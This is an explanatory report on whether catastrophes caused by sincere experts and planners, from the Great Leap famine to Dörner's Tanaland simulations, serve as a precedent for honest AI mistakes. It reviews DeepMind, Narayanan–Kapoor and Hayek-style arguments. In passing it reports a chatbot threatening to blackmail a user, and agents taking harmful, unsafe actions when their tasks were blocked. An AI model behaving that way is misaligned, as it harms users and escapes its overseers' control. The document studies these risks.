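# Catastrophic errors by well-intentioned experts and planners as a precedent for AI

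## What a sincere expert catastrophe is, and how it bears on AI

Some of the largest man-made disasters began with qualified people who were trying to help. Officials drew up a farm policy to end hunger, and a famine followed. Doctors gave parents advice that was meant to protect their babies but caused some of them to die. These cases bear on AI because people now ask AI systems for medical, financial and policy advice and have begun to let them plan and carry out work on their own. If able, well-meaning people have caused mass death by being wrong, what does that imply for an AI system doing similar work when neither the system nor its users have bad aims?

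Most of the evidence comes from five cases. The Great Leap famine killed tens of millions of people in China around 1960, after the government collectivised farming and imposed new planting methods. China's one-child policy began around 1980, after scientists from the country's missile programme used population projections to argue for it. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded during a safety test in April 1986. Doctors have more than once agreed on a harmful practice, such as laying babies on their fronts to sleep. In finance, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed in 1998, and banks' trust in models of mortgage risk helped cause the 2008 crisis.

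### Sincere error, and how to tell it from its neighbours

A sincere expert error is a mistaken judgement by a qualified person or body that believed it and meant to do good. Suppose an engineer certifies a bridge that later falls. She acted with malice if she wanted it to fall, and committed fraud if she knew the steel was weak but signed for a fee. She was negligent if she believed the certificate but had skipped a load calculation that any competent colleague would have run. Negligence is harder to separate from sincere error, because a negligent person can be sincere. If she ran every calculation and an earthquake larger than any on record brought the bridge down, she made no error and had bad luck. In the clearest case of sincere error, she did the work carefully but relied on a theory of loads that was wrong.

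People who write about AI have already argued over how sincere error differs from negligence. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to sorting AI disasters into accidents and misuse ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and that good intentions don't excuse failing to look. Several commenters replied that the word doesn't absolve anyone. One pointed to President Jimmy Carter's commission on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. The commenters seem right about what the word means, but the post still seems right that good intentions are not an excuse, because showing that someone was sincere establishes what they believed and not how hard they had tried to find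 out.

It is hard to establish even that a planner believed in a plan, because the people who knew best what the planner thought, above all the planner, usually had a stake in the answer. An official who will lose his post if a scheme fails has reason to defend it in public, and after defending it long enough he may well come to believe in it. Hope of advancement can have the same effect. A ministry is harder still to judge, since it may include believers, doubters who keep quiet, and clerks who report the figures their superiors want. Conduct tends to be better evidence than statements. It helps to know whether an expert's private letters matched her public claims, whether she applied the advice to her own children or her own money, and how she responded to the first bad news.

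For the argument about AI, though, how pure the experts' motives were matters less than whether the disaster would still have happened if everyone involved had been honest and well-meaning. If it would have, the case bears directly on an AI system with good aims. A disaster caused mainly by people's fear for their careers bears on AI only if something in the system's situation has the same effect as that fear.

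### Advisers, planners and honest AI mistakes

An adviser makes recommendations, and someone else decides whether to follow them. A planner is a person, body or system that makes decisions many others carry out. An agronomist who tells a farmer to sow more densely is an adviser, and the farmer can try it on one field first. A ministry that orders every farm in the country to do so is a planner, and no field is left for comparison. But an adviser can come to have a planner's reach. When every clinic follows the same guideline, the committee that wrote it has that reach, whatever its formal powers. An AI model that answers questions from millions of people is in a similar position, since one wrong belief in the model can reach all of them as advice in the same week.

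An AI system makes an honest mistake when it causes harm without knowing that its output will do so, and no user has ill intent. Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI assistant which painkiller suits a patient. If the assistant has learned an outdated table of drug interactions and therefore recommends a drug that makes the patient ill, that is an honest mistake. If it has the right table but recommends the dangerous drug because its training rewarded sales of that brand, the fault is misalignment. If the person asking wants to poison the patient and the assistant helps, it is misuse.

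Much writing on AI catastrophe considers only misalignment and misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's) would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, and would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse if aligned. An aligned system that gives a well-intentioned user a disastrously wrong answer fits neither category. Other documents do include mistakes. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's AI model, Claude, that lists "mistakes by AI models" alongside human misuse and harmful AI values as routes to large-scale catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which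 arise from interactions among many actors.

These works differ in how broadly they define honest mistakes. Shah and colleagues call an AI system misaligned only if it causes harm knowingly, but they define "knowing" very broadly. They count a model as misaligned even if training has taught it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good, so the AI counterpart of a true believer falls outside their category of mistakes. Real planners have often been wrong about values and facts at the same time. Under this definition, an AI that was wrong about values, like a planner who thought progress justified a generation's hunger, would be misaligned, while one that was wrong only about facts, like a planner who expected harvests to double, would be making an honest mistake.

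The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more loosely, as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin him, which no one had intended. Read literally, the definition would also cover a system prone to honest errors, such as wrong drug advice, since nobody intends those either. So a claim about how much of the danger comes from mistakes needs to be checked against the definition it relies on.

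Observers may also be unable to tell the two apart. According to the guidance in *Constitutional adapters*, flawed training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of it, and the remedy for both is enough human oversight to notice and correct the fault. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes a borderline case involving AI agents, systems that take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. When errors in their surroundings block a task, agents trained to be helpful can shift from reliable work to unguided exploration that includes harmful and unsafe actions, even though nobody has attacked them or asked them to do harm. Whether such an agent "knew" an action was unsafe is much harder to settle than in the pharmacy example.

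### The argument from precedent

With these terms in hand, the argument from past disasters to AI runs in four steps.

1. Able people who meant well have made errors that killed or ruined others on a very large scale.
2. Certain causes turned those errors into catastrophes, while most expert errors stay small.
3. AI systems that advise or plan will share those causes.
4. So honest AI mistakes could be catastrophic, even with well-behaved systems and decent users.

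Much of the dispute over step 2 depends on a few properties of judgement and of the world, including calibration, which is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives rain a 90 per cent chance, it rains on about nine such days in ten. Overconfidence adds to the damage from the original error, because a planner who puts the chance of failure near zero keeps no grain in reserve and sees no point in testing the plan first.

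Feedback delay is the time between a decision and the first clear sign of its effects. A cook who oversalts the soup finds out in a minute, whereas a policy on births takes about twenty years to affect the workforce. Harm accumulates during the delay. If a practice kills 1,000 people a year and its effect takes ten years to become visible, it has killed 10,000 before anybody has grounds to stop it.

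Correlated errors are errors that several judges or models make together, so they don't catch each other's mistakes. Suppose three doctors each misread one scan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread the same scan about once in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three learned from the same faulty textbook, that rate can approach one in ten, and the second and third opinions then add confidence but catch few errors. Copies of a single AI model are close to this extreme because they share all their training.

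Step 3 extends the argument from people to machines by analogy. *Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general form: some conclusion C holds of B; A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways; therefore C holds of A. In the post's example, cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, so governments should also regulate AI, which may do more harm than good too. The argument depends on which similarities are relevant. An AI adviser does not tire, has no pension to protect and has read more than any minister. Those differences weaken the present argument only so far as they bear on the causes in step 2, and an adviser with no pension to protect can still be overconfident.

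People often argue about AI from precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the think tank RAND, considered nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy, so a poor analogy can do practical harm. Most of this work is about how to govern a dangerous technology. The precedent of expert error instead concerns the reliability of whoever gives the advice, but it is open to the same doubts about method.

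The standing objection is that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare, because a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of military device while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that most of the works reviewed do not need a close likeness, because they use history to supply concepts, to warn about what failed, or to make it possible to discuss bold proposals. The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. That is a useful warning to anyone drafting an AI treaty, even though software is very different from uranium. Differences can also be instructive. Software is harder for inspectors to monitor than nuclear material, which is a reason not to copy the nuclear inspectorate in full.

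Other limits are harder to answer. We can't rerun history with one factor changed, and Hatz adds that nuclear history is a single case whose record may be biased. The familiar version of events can also be wrong. KHK Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, from a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, disputes the popular story that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It calls that account "too simple", and a lesson for AI drawn from it would have the same flaw.

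A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that skill and good intentions rule out catastrophe. If the same cause turns up in a famine, a reactor and a hospital ward, that is good reason to look for it in AI systems. Researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times and change one factor, which historians cannot do with past events. But the cases don't show how often expert plans end in catastrophe, because a list of disasters leaves out every plan that worked. Whether these five cases are a fair sample of expert work would have to be argued separately.

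Four views of the precedent diverge at different steps. Some people think planners fail because they cannot know enough. A central office lacks local knowledge, which is what people know about their own circumstances and often never write down. People who hold this view reject any version of step 2 that blames a correctable fault such as poor calibration, and they expect a more intelligent planner, human or machine, to fail in the same way. Others dispute step 2 because they think experts err all the time and institutions turn ordinary errors into catastrophes, by punishing people who report bad news or by removing anyone with the power to call a halt. Step 3 then becomes a question about the governments and companies that would use AI, and hardly about AI itself.

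A more hopeful camp rejects step 3, arguing that AI advisers would prevent such errors because they would be better calibrated than the planners were and would read the reports the planners ignored. The remaining objection is to step 4. Shah and colleagues expect AI mistakes to cause severe harm, their term for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. They also dispute step 1, because they think human mistakes hardly ever cause harm that severe.

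## The view that honest AI mistakes are a minor source of catastrophe

Shah and colleagues think ordinary precautions will deal with honest AI mistakes, and that a developer worried about severe harm should put its effort elsewhere. They hold this view even for systems that would match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. Their paper runs to more than 100 pages and spends about two on honest mistakes before setting the subject aside.

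### Why ordinary precautions might be enough

The paper separates four risk areas by who, if anyone, is the adversary, because that determines which remedies work. In misuse, the adversary is the user, so the developer restricts access and watches for attacks. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which the developer should treat like an employee who might be a spy. Structural risks have no single culprit, so the remedy is often a new norm or institution. Mistakes have no adversary and arise because the world is complicated. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut.

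Nobody in that story is trying to get round the precautions. A breaker that trips at a set current will protect the line whatever the agent believes about the line's condition, whereas a saboteur would first look for a way to disable the breaker. Shah and colleagues add that defences built against attackers should also stop mistakes. A payment system that prevents a thief from emptying an account will probably also stop a clerk who adds three extra zeros to a payment by mistake.

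They then argue from the record that testing and other standard safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely", and should work about as well on AI mistakes. They add that the good record partly reflects the fact that severe harm is "a very high bar". They don't set an exact threshold. A fatal crash by a self-driving car would not count, since human drivers kill people regularly, but the permanent destruction of humanity would. They leave society to judge the cases in between, which would include a famine that killed tens of millions.

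Safety engineering's record is also narrower than it sounds, because it comes from places like factories, where engineers can run the same process many times and faults usually show up soon. That record is weak evidence about decisions made without safety engineering, and a national farm policy can't be tested in a laboratory the way a car can. Shah and colleagues do make their forecast conditional on people continuing to apply these practices to AI, so it is partly a prediction about institutions. Someone who expects governments to skip the testing can accept everything the paper says about engineering and still be worried.

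The paper proposes four ways to reduce the remaining risk. Since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, the main one is to make AI systems more capable. Another is to keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous, as the leaders of the United States and China did when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Developers can also use a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before it takes effect. A shield kept an AI system for cooling data centres from pushing the equipment outside its safe operating range. Finally, developers can deploy in stages, starting where errors do little harm and fixing faults before moving to riskier uses, as makers of self-driving cars have done.

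These remedies suit some jobs much better than others. Engineers can build a shield for a data centre because they know which temperatures are safe. Building one for economic advice would require knowing which policies are safe, which is most of the adviser's job. Staged deployment can be used in more fields, including medicine, where clinical trials are a version of it, but it depends on the harm appearing before the next stage begins.

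Shah and colleagues name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm: military use, where competition could push a country to deploy AI despite the danger, and research. An AI system might invent something destructive without recognising the danger, and they suggest that this could have happened with "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) if scientists had not already warned about it. They also imagine an AI system designing a new compound with unexpected properties like those of ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Studying the system's reasoning would not reveal the danger, because the system would not have identified it either. Research is a large exception, because it is one of the main things that developers want advanced AI to do, and keeping AI out of it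 would give up much of the benefit that Shah and colleagues hope for.

### Slow disasters and the definition of a mistake

Under the paper's definition, a mistake is a sequence of outputs that directly causes harm and is short enough that the surrounding society stays roughly constant while the AI system acts. The burnt-out transmission line clearly qualifies. Another of the paper's examples, a chatbot's suggestion to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, also qualifies if somebody eats the pizza.

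Suppose an AI adviser recommends a new sowing method to a farm ministry. The ministry adopts it, local officials enforce it for three years, and the harvest fails. This falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake. The recommendation may have been only a page long, but it did not directly cause the harm, because hundreds of people made decisions in between. If the system was instead a planner issuing new orders every season, the case would still fall outside the definition, because its outputs were not a short sequence. Most of the disasters in this report unfolded over months or decades, so they don't refute the claim that mistakes in this sense will rarely cause severe harm. The last hours at Chernobyl are closer to the kind of event Shah and colleagues mean.

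The farm case fits one of the paper's two descriptions of structural risks but may not fit the other. The first covers harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. The second, in the paper's summary, covers harms that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. If better advice from that one system would have saved the harvest, the case does not fit the second description, and it had already failed the test for a mistake. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas are not exhaustive, and slow harm from one adviser's sincere error seems to be among the harms that none of them covers.

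The paper's low estimate for mistakes can't serve as a low estimate for bad advice that institutions carry out over years. Counting such advice as a structural risk would change little, because the paper sets structural risks aside too. Having time "in principle" to correct a mistake also helps only if people can tell that something has gone wrong. Three years is plenty of time to abandon a sowing method if someone can see after one season that it has failed. But if feedback takes much longer, or officials conceal the first bad harvest, nobody knows to use that time.

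The paper's own account of how mistakes arise fits slow disasters fairly well. Doctors often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that reads only the digital records may make decisions without it. Systems that split a large problem into parts can lose sight of the overall goal while working on one part, or misuse a part's solution when combining them. Shah and colleagues compare this second failure to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough. They describe all of these as problems of missing context, which can occur in long sequences of action as well as short ones.

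### Accidents as a job for deployers and regulators

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations staying in control. They see AI accidents as the kind of problem that industries already know how to handle. They argue that developers and the organisations that deploy AI should carry the main responsibility, that market forces will often give them enough reason to be careful, and that safety regulation should cover the cases where market forces don't.

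Many safeguards against AI mistakes come from engineering and computer security. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker halts operations once a measure crosses a preset limit, as stock exchanges now do following the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Designers can also make actions reversible and give an AI system access only to what its task requires. These safeguards don't depend on the AI system being right, which is a strength when the worry is sincere error.

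Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that markets reward care comes from self-driving cars, where they think safety helped determine how companies fared. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, also leads on safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are a small sample, but the effect is believable because when a car hits a pedestrian, it is clear whose car it was.

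They also give social media's recommendation algorithms as a counterexample. Critics blame the algorithms for many social ills, yet market forces did not make the companies careful and regulators were slow to act. One reason they offer is that harm from a feed is very hard to trace to the product, and researchers still dispute how much there is. Harm from AI advice is probably also hard to trace, more like harm from a feed than from a car. If a popular AI model gives slightly wrong guidance on infant care, the extra deaths will be scattered among families who did many other things as well. Nobody will be able to trace any single death to the model, so the company is unlikely to lose customers over them.

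Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons their optimism might prove wrong. Competition could be fierce enough to override the usual caution, though their analysis excludes military AI. A company could also be so large that its failure would harm much of society, and its going out of business afterwards would not undo the damage. They imagine a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They recommend resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their measures include early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and enough competition that society doesn't depend on one system. Competition may matter most for sincere errors, since a wrong belief does less damage when other advisers don't share it.

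Resilience can help only if it has been built, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it. They wrote this in a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares the essay's name, while defending resilience against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. The post is about misuse, but if governments remain reluctant, the reassurance about accidents loses one of its main supports.

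### Whether more capable systems will run out of mistakes

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (January 2025) challenges both camps most directly. It argues that more capable systems keep making mistakes because they take on harder problems. Serious errors could even become more numerous as AI improves. Suppose one system makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets one in 100 seriously wrong, which is ten serious errors. Its successor is ten times as reliable, so people trust it with 100,000 decisions a year. It makes 100 serious errors, and each is likely to be more harmful if people have also given it more important decisions.

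Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the premise. They think some tasks, such as forecasting elections, involve so much chance that trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve, and they predict that AI won't do much better. If they are right, more capable AI will not eliminate errors from plans that depend on such forecasts.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured what kind of errors models make as tasks get harder. They divided error into two parts:

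Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the truth, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a field will yield 10 tonnes. A model that predicts 14 every time has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that predicts 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers put each question to a model at least 30 times, using science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related behaviour. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers therefore predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through erratic behaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

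This gives limited support to the claim that capable systems will keep making mistakes. The models dated from 2025, and today's strongest are well ahead of them. Total error can also fall while variance makes up a larger share of it. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On those questions, variance tended to become a larger share of the remaining error, though the trend was noisy.

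The planners' errors were also mostly consistent rather than erratic. An official with a false theory of sowing gives the same wrong answer every time. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent error as the counterpart of misalignment, but on a science question it may only reflect a false belief. When they averaged repeated answers from one model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. Asking again therefore helps with an erratic adviser but not with a sincerely mistaken one. It is also impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone and tried again.

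Shah and colleagues would probably reply that a more capable system makes fewer mistakes on any given task, and that nobody has to give it a harder task until it has proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misalignment, that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They have since worked on how to measure reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a new way of evaluating AI agents, and the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports their suggestion that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

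The reply is good when the easier task resembles the harder one and results come quickly. Even then, a test can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

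Proving a system in stages also takes time. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase, which lets developers test at each step. They don't assume that growth will be smooth over calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development until people have very little time to notice problems. Filan, in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, raised the concern that step-by-step testing would be hard to carry out at that pace. Slow harms are hard to test for even at today's pace. If a policy takes 20 years to show its effects, testers can't tell a disastrous version from a good one in a two-year trial, however carefully they run it.

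## The view that planners fail because they cannot know enough

Longer trials help only if a planner can learn what the plan requires from them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can never learn enough. His essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) answered the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets.

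### From missing knowledge to disaster

Hayek conceded that if one mind had all the facts about what people want and what resources exist, finding the best use of those resources would be a matter of logic. But no one has all of them. Separate people hold what Hayek called "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" (quoted in Acemoglu 2023). A lorry driver, for example, knows that he will be coming back half empty on Thursday, and a shopkeeper knows which stock she could spare if deliveries stopped.

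Much of this knowledge never reaches the centre. People can't put some of it into words, and more is lost when officials compile statistics. A clerk who reports 400 tonnes of timber, for example, has added together wood of different quality in different places. Circumstances also change quickly, so the lorry may be full by the time the planner's instructions arrive. Hayek concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions.

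Those people still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises. A can maker then uses less tin because it costs more, even if she never hears about the mine. This is roughly what a planner with perfect knowledge would have ordered.

Planners' lack of knowledge explains why central planning might be wasteful, but not why it might kill people. A planner without local knowledge could misallocate tin for decades and leave everyone only somewhat poorer. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, adds that neither Hayek nor Ludwig von Mises, an earlier critic of socialism, gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

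In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott tried to explain how planning becomes deadly. He thought a full disaster needs four conditions together. Officials must have a simplified description of society, such as a land register or a table of crop yields. They must believe in high modernism, meaning that they trust science to redesign how people live and treat whatever the description leaves out as unimportant. The state must be willing and able to force the plan on people, and society must be too weak to resist, often because of war or revolution.

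Simplified maps and records are often useful. A health service, for example, needs records to trace an epidemic. They become dangerous when officials remake the world to match them. In Scott's opening example, German scientific foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because their tables measured timber. The first crop of spruce grew well on soil that the old forest had enriched. Later crops did much worse, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

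That mistake was expensive but did not cause mass deaths, and Scott attributes such differences to the absence of some of the four conditions. In the 1970s the Tanzanian government moved millions of people into planned villages with little regard for what they knew about their own land, and farming suffered. In Scott's account the scheme was still far less destructive than Soviet collectivisation, because the Tanzanian state was weaker and less willing to be brutal, and because peasants could run away, smuggle and comply slowly. Amartya Sen's claim that famines don't occur in working democracies is consistent with Scott's explanation.

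Scott's account fits government plans better than it fits bad advice. Parents laid their babies face down to sleep because they trusted doctors, and no state forced them to. An adviser that millions of people trust might therefore do great harm without Scott's last two conditions, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist it. An AI system might also supply the first two by giving officials a much more detailed picture of society and more confidence in it, but whether anyone can refuse the resulting plans depends on politics.

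### What volunteers did with complete power

Historical planners had careers to protect and subordinates who misled them, so it is hard to tell how much of their failure was due to poor judgement. In the 1970s and 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues removed most of those complications by asking volunteers to govern computer-simulated places.

Tanaland was an invented region of Africa where one group grew crops and another kept cattle and sheep. Funke (1986), in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, a review of research on complex problem solving, reports that 12 students with an average IQ of 122 took part. The simulation linked about 50 variables. The researchers asked each student to act as an agricultural and technical adviser and improve the inhabitants' lives, but the students were effectively planners, because the inhabitants could not refuse their measures. Terse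 Systems' *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a blogger's summary of Dörner's book of that name, describes the students' powers as dictatorial and says they could review their policies in six sessions over ten simulated years.

Most participants improved the food supply with fertiliser and expanded medical care. More children survived, people lived longer, and everything went well for three sessions. Then famine broke out, typically around the 88th month, and the farming population fell below its starting level. In other runs the cattle starved or the groundwater ran out. Only one player finished with a stable population that was much better off. According to Funke, almost all the participants wrecked a system that had been stable when they took over, even though they cared about the task and kept taking more measures.

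In a passage quoted by the blog Leadership Reverie (2022), Dörner says the famine was inevitable because food increased linearly while population increased exponentially. Suppose a village has 1,000 people and 1,100 yearly rations of food. A new governor opens a clinic, which makes the population grow by 5 per cent a year, and brings in fertiliser, which adds 60 rations a year.

| Year | People | Rations | Surplus |
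|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,216 | 1,340 | 124 |
| 8 | 1,477 | 1,580 | 103 |
| 12 | 1,796 | 1,820 | 24 |
| 13 | 1,886 | 1,880 | −6 |
| 16 | 2,183 | 2,060 | −123 |

For four years the surplus grows, and the governor has good reason to think her policy works. After eight years there is still more spare food than when she began. The shortage arrives in year 13, when the village is adding about 90 people a year but only 60 rations. Closing the clinic then would be cruel, and it would not remove the people who are already there. The surplus stopped growing in year five, but she would have noticed this warning sign only if she had tracked the change in the surplus instead of its size.

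In Lohhausen, the later and larger experiment, 48 people each ran a simulated small town with about 2,000 variables. *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a post about the same book on the blog Why Iraq Happened, says that the participants acted as mayor, controlled spending and made the main strategic decisions. The town also owned a watch factory. They governed for ten simulated years, which Dörner's charts divide into eight sessions. Some towns prospered, while in others businesses failed and unemployment soared.

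To find out why, the researchers compared the 12 best governors with the 12 worst. Neither intelligence nor education explained the difference, according to Dörner (1983) in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty. The good governors worked out what a vague goal such as "better" meant, and kept to their priorities from one session to the next. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also made more decisions and supported each main measure with others, for example by pairing a housing programme with a way to pay for it. The poor governors acted like a repair service, attending to the most conspicuous problem until a more conspicuous one appeared. They were also less likely to stop and examine their own methods, and *Why Iraq Happened* adds that they tended to treat guesses as facts that needed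 no testing.

Failure sometimes changed how these volunteers treated the people they governed. Dörner saw one participant respond to a famine by saying that the inhabitants must tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others threatened workers with execution for "sabotage" when production fell. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the logic of failure* (2016) records another way to avoid admitting failure, which was to decide that the famine was desirable because it would correct the population imbalance. None of these people had a job to lose, so the urge to defend a failing plan does not depend on fear for a career. However, people may say things about simulated villagers that they would not say about real ones.

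The comparison between good and bad governors is also weaker than it looks. The researchers grouped the governors by their results and then searched for differences, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Causation may also run the other way, since a mayor whose town is collapsing has more emergencies to jump between. Dörner and Reither anticipated the objection that real officials know more than students and decide in groups. They accepted the point about groups but replied that officials often lack expertise too. Funke points out that this reply relies entirely on the simulations being realistic, which he doubts. Dörner did have a real case in mind, a man-made catastrophe in Burkina Faso in the area of a development aid project (Dörner 1990), but one resemblance doesn't validate a computer model. Terse Systems recounts a further experiment in which 15 senior managers did significantly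 better than 15 students on every measure.

These experiments only partly support Hayek. The players failed through poor judgement rather than lack of knowledge, since any of them could have looked up the data on Tanaland's groundwater and population. An AI system that can calculate compound growth may not share this fault, though researchers have had to test this by putting AI models in charge of simulated societies. If all planners' errors were of this kind, better advisers could prevent them, but Hayek claims that even a planner who was excellent at calculation would fail because it would never receive the right numbers.

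### Whether AI could bring the knowledge to the centre

Lange thought computers had settled the matter. In 1967, he proposed putting the economy's equations on an electronic computer and getting the solution "in less than a second" (quoted in Boettke 2023). That answers only half of Hayek's objection, because even a fast computer needs someone to supply local facts, such as which lorries are half-empty.

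Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI could overcome both difficulties by turning local knowledge into data that a central office can copy, and by processing far more data than any human office could. The AI they consider is a hypothetical one that can do all the cognitive work people do, which no one has shown today's systems can do. Their model is about who should own and control the assets of a business, such as a chain of cafés with a headquarters and local managers.

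Two quantities decide the simplest case. The multiplier λ is how much more a manager's investment of effort is worth, at the margin, when headquarters directs all the cafés together. The fraction α is how much of that effort's value the manager could realise alone, compared with working alongside headquarters. With two managers, central ownership produces more in total whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 1.6. It can also be better below that figure.

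So far the model has assumed that headquarters knows the neighbourhoods. Suppose instead that only the manager knows what local customers like, and that she cannot pass the knowledge on. The ovens are then useless to headquarters without her, and she has more reason to learn about her customers if she owns the ovens. Local ownership now produces more, which is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form. But if AI can extract her knowledge from sales records, cameras and transcripts, headquarters can use it without her, and central ownership produces more again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think retail is already moving this way. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that Walmart's analysts, with detailed sales data, can now know better than the shopkeeper.

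Headquarters must also be able to digest what it receives. For a chain of N similar cafés, of which the centre can process only K at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 cafés and α still at one fifth, if headquarters can process 25 of the cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 4.8 before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

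The argument is convincing about cafés, where a bad decision shows up in the week's takings. It is much less useful for understanding catastrophes, because the model leaves out honest mistakes by headquarters. A false belief at headquarters can ruin all 100 cafés at once, while a manager who misjudges her customers ruins only her own. Central control could therefore raise both average output and the risk of a very large loss. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that machine learning does worst in rare situations with little data, and a policy that no country has tried is such a situation.

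### Replies, and the part of Hayek's argument that survives

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks that AI could instead move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. He points out that much unwritten knowledge sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. With advanced AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does and might no longer need the chain. If such tools spread quickly and several companies compete to supply them, AI could disperse control.

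That would remove the central planner, but people might still all make the same error. Two years before that exchange, Acemoglu imagined a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. Hayek's defence of local decisions assumes that local people draw on different knowledge, which is less likely to hold if they all consult the same model.

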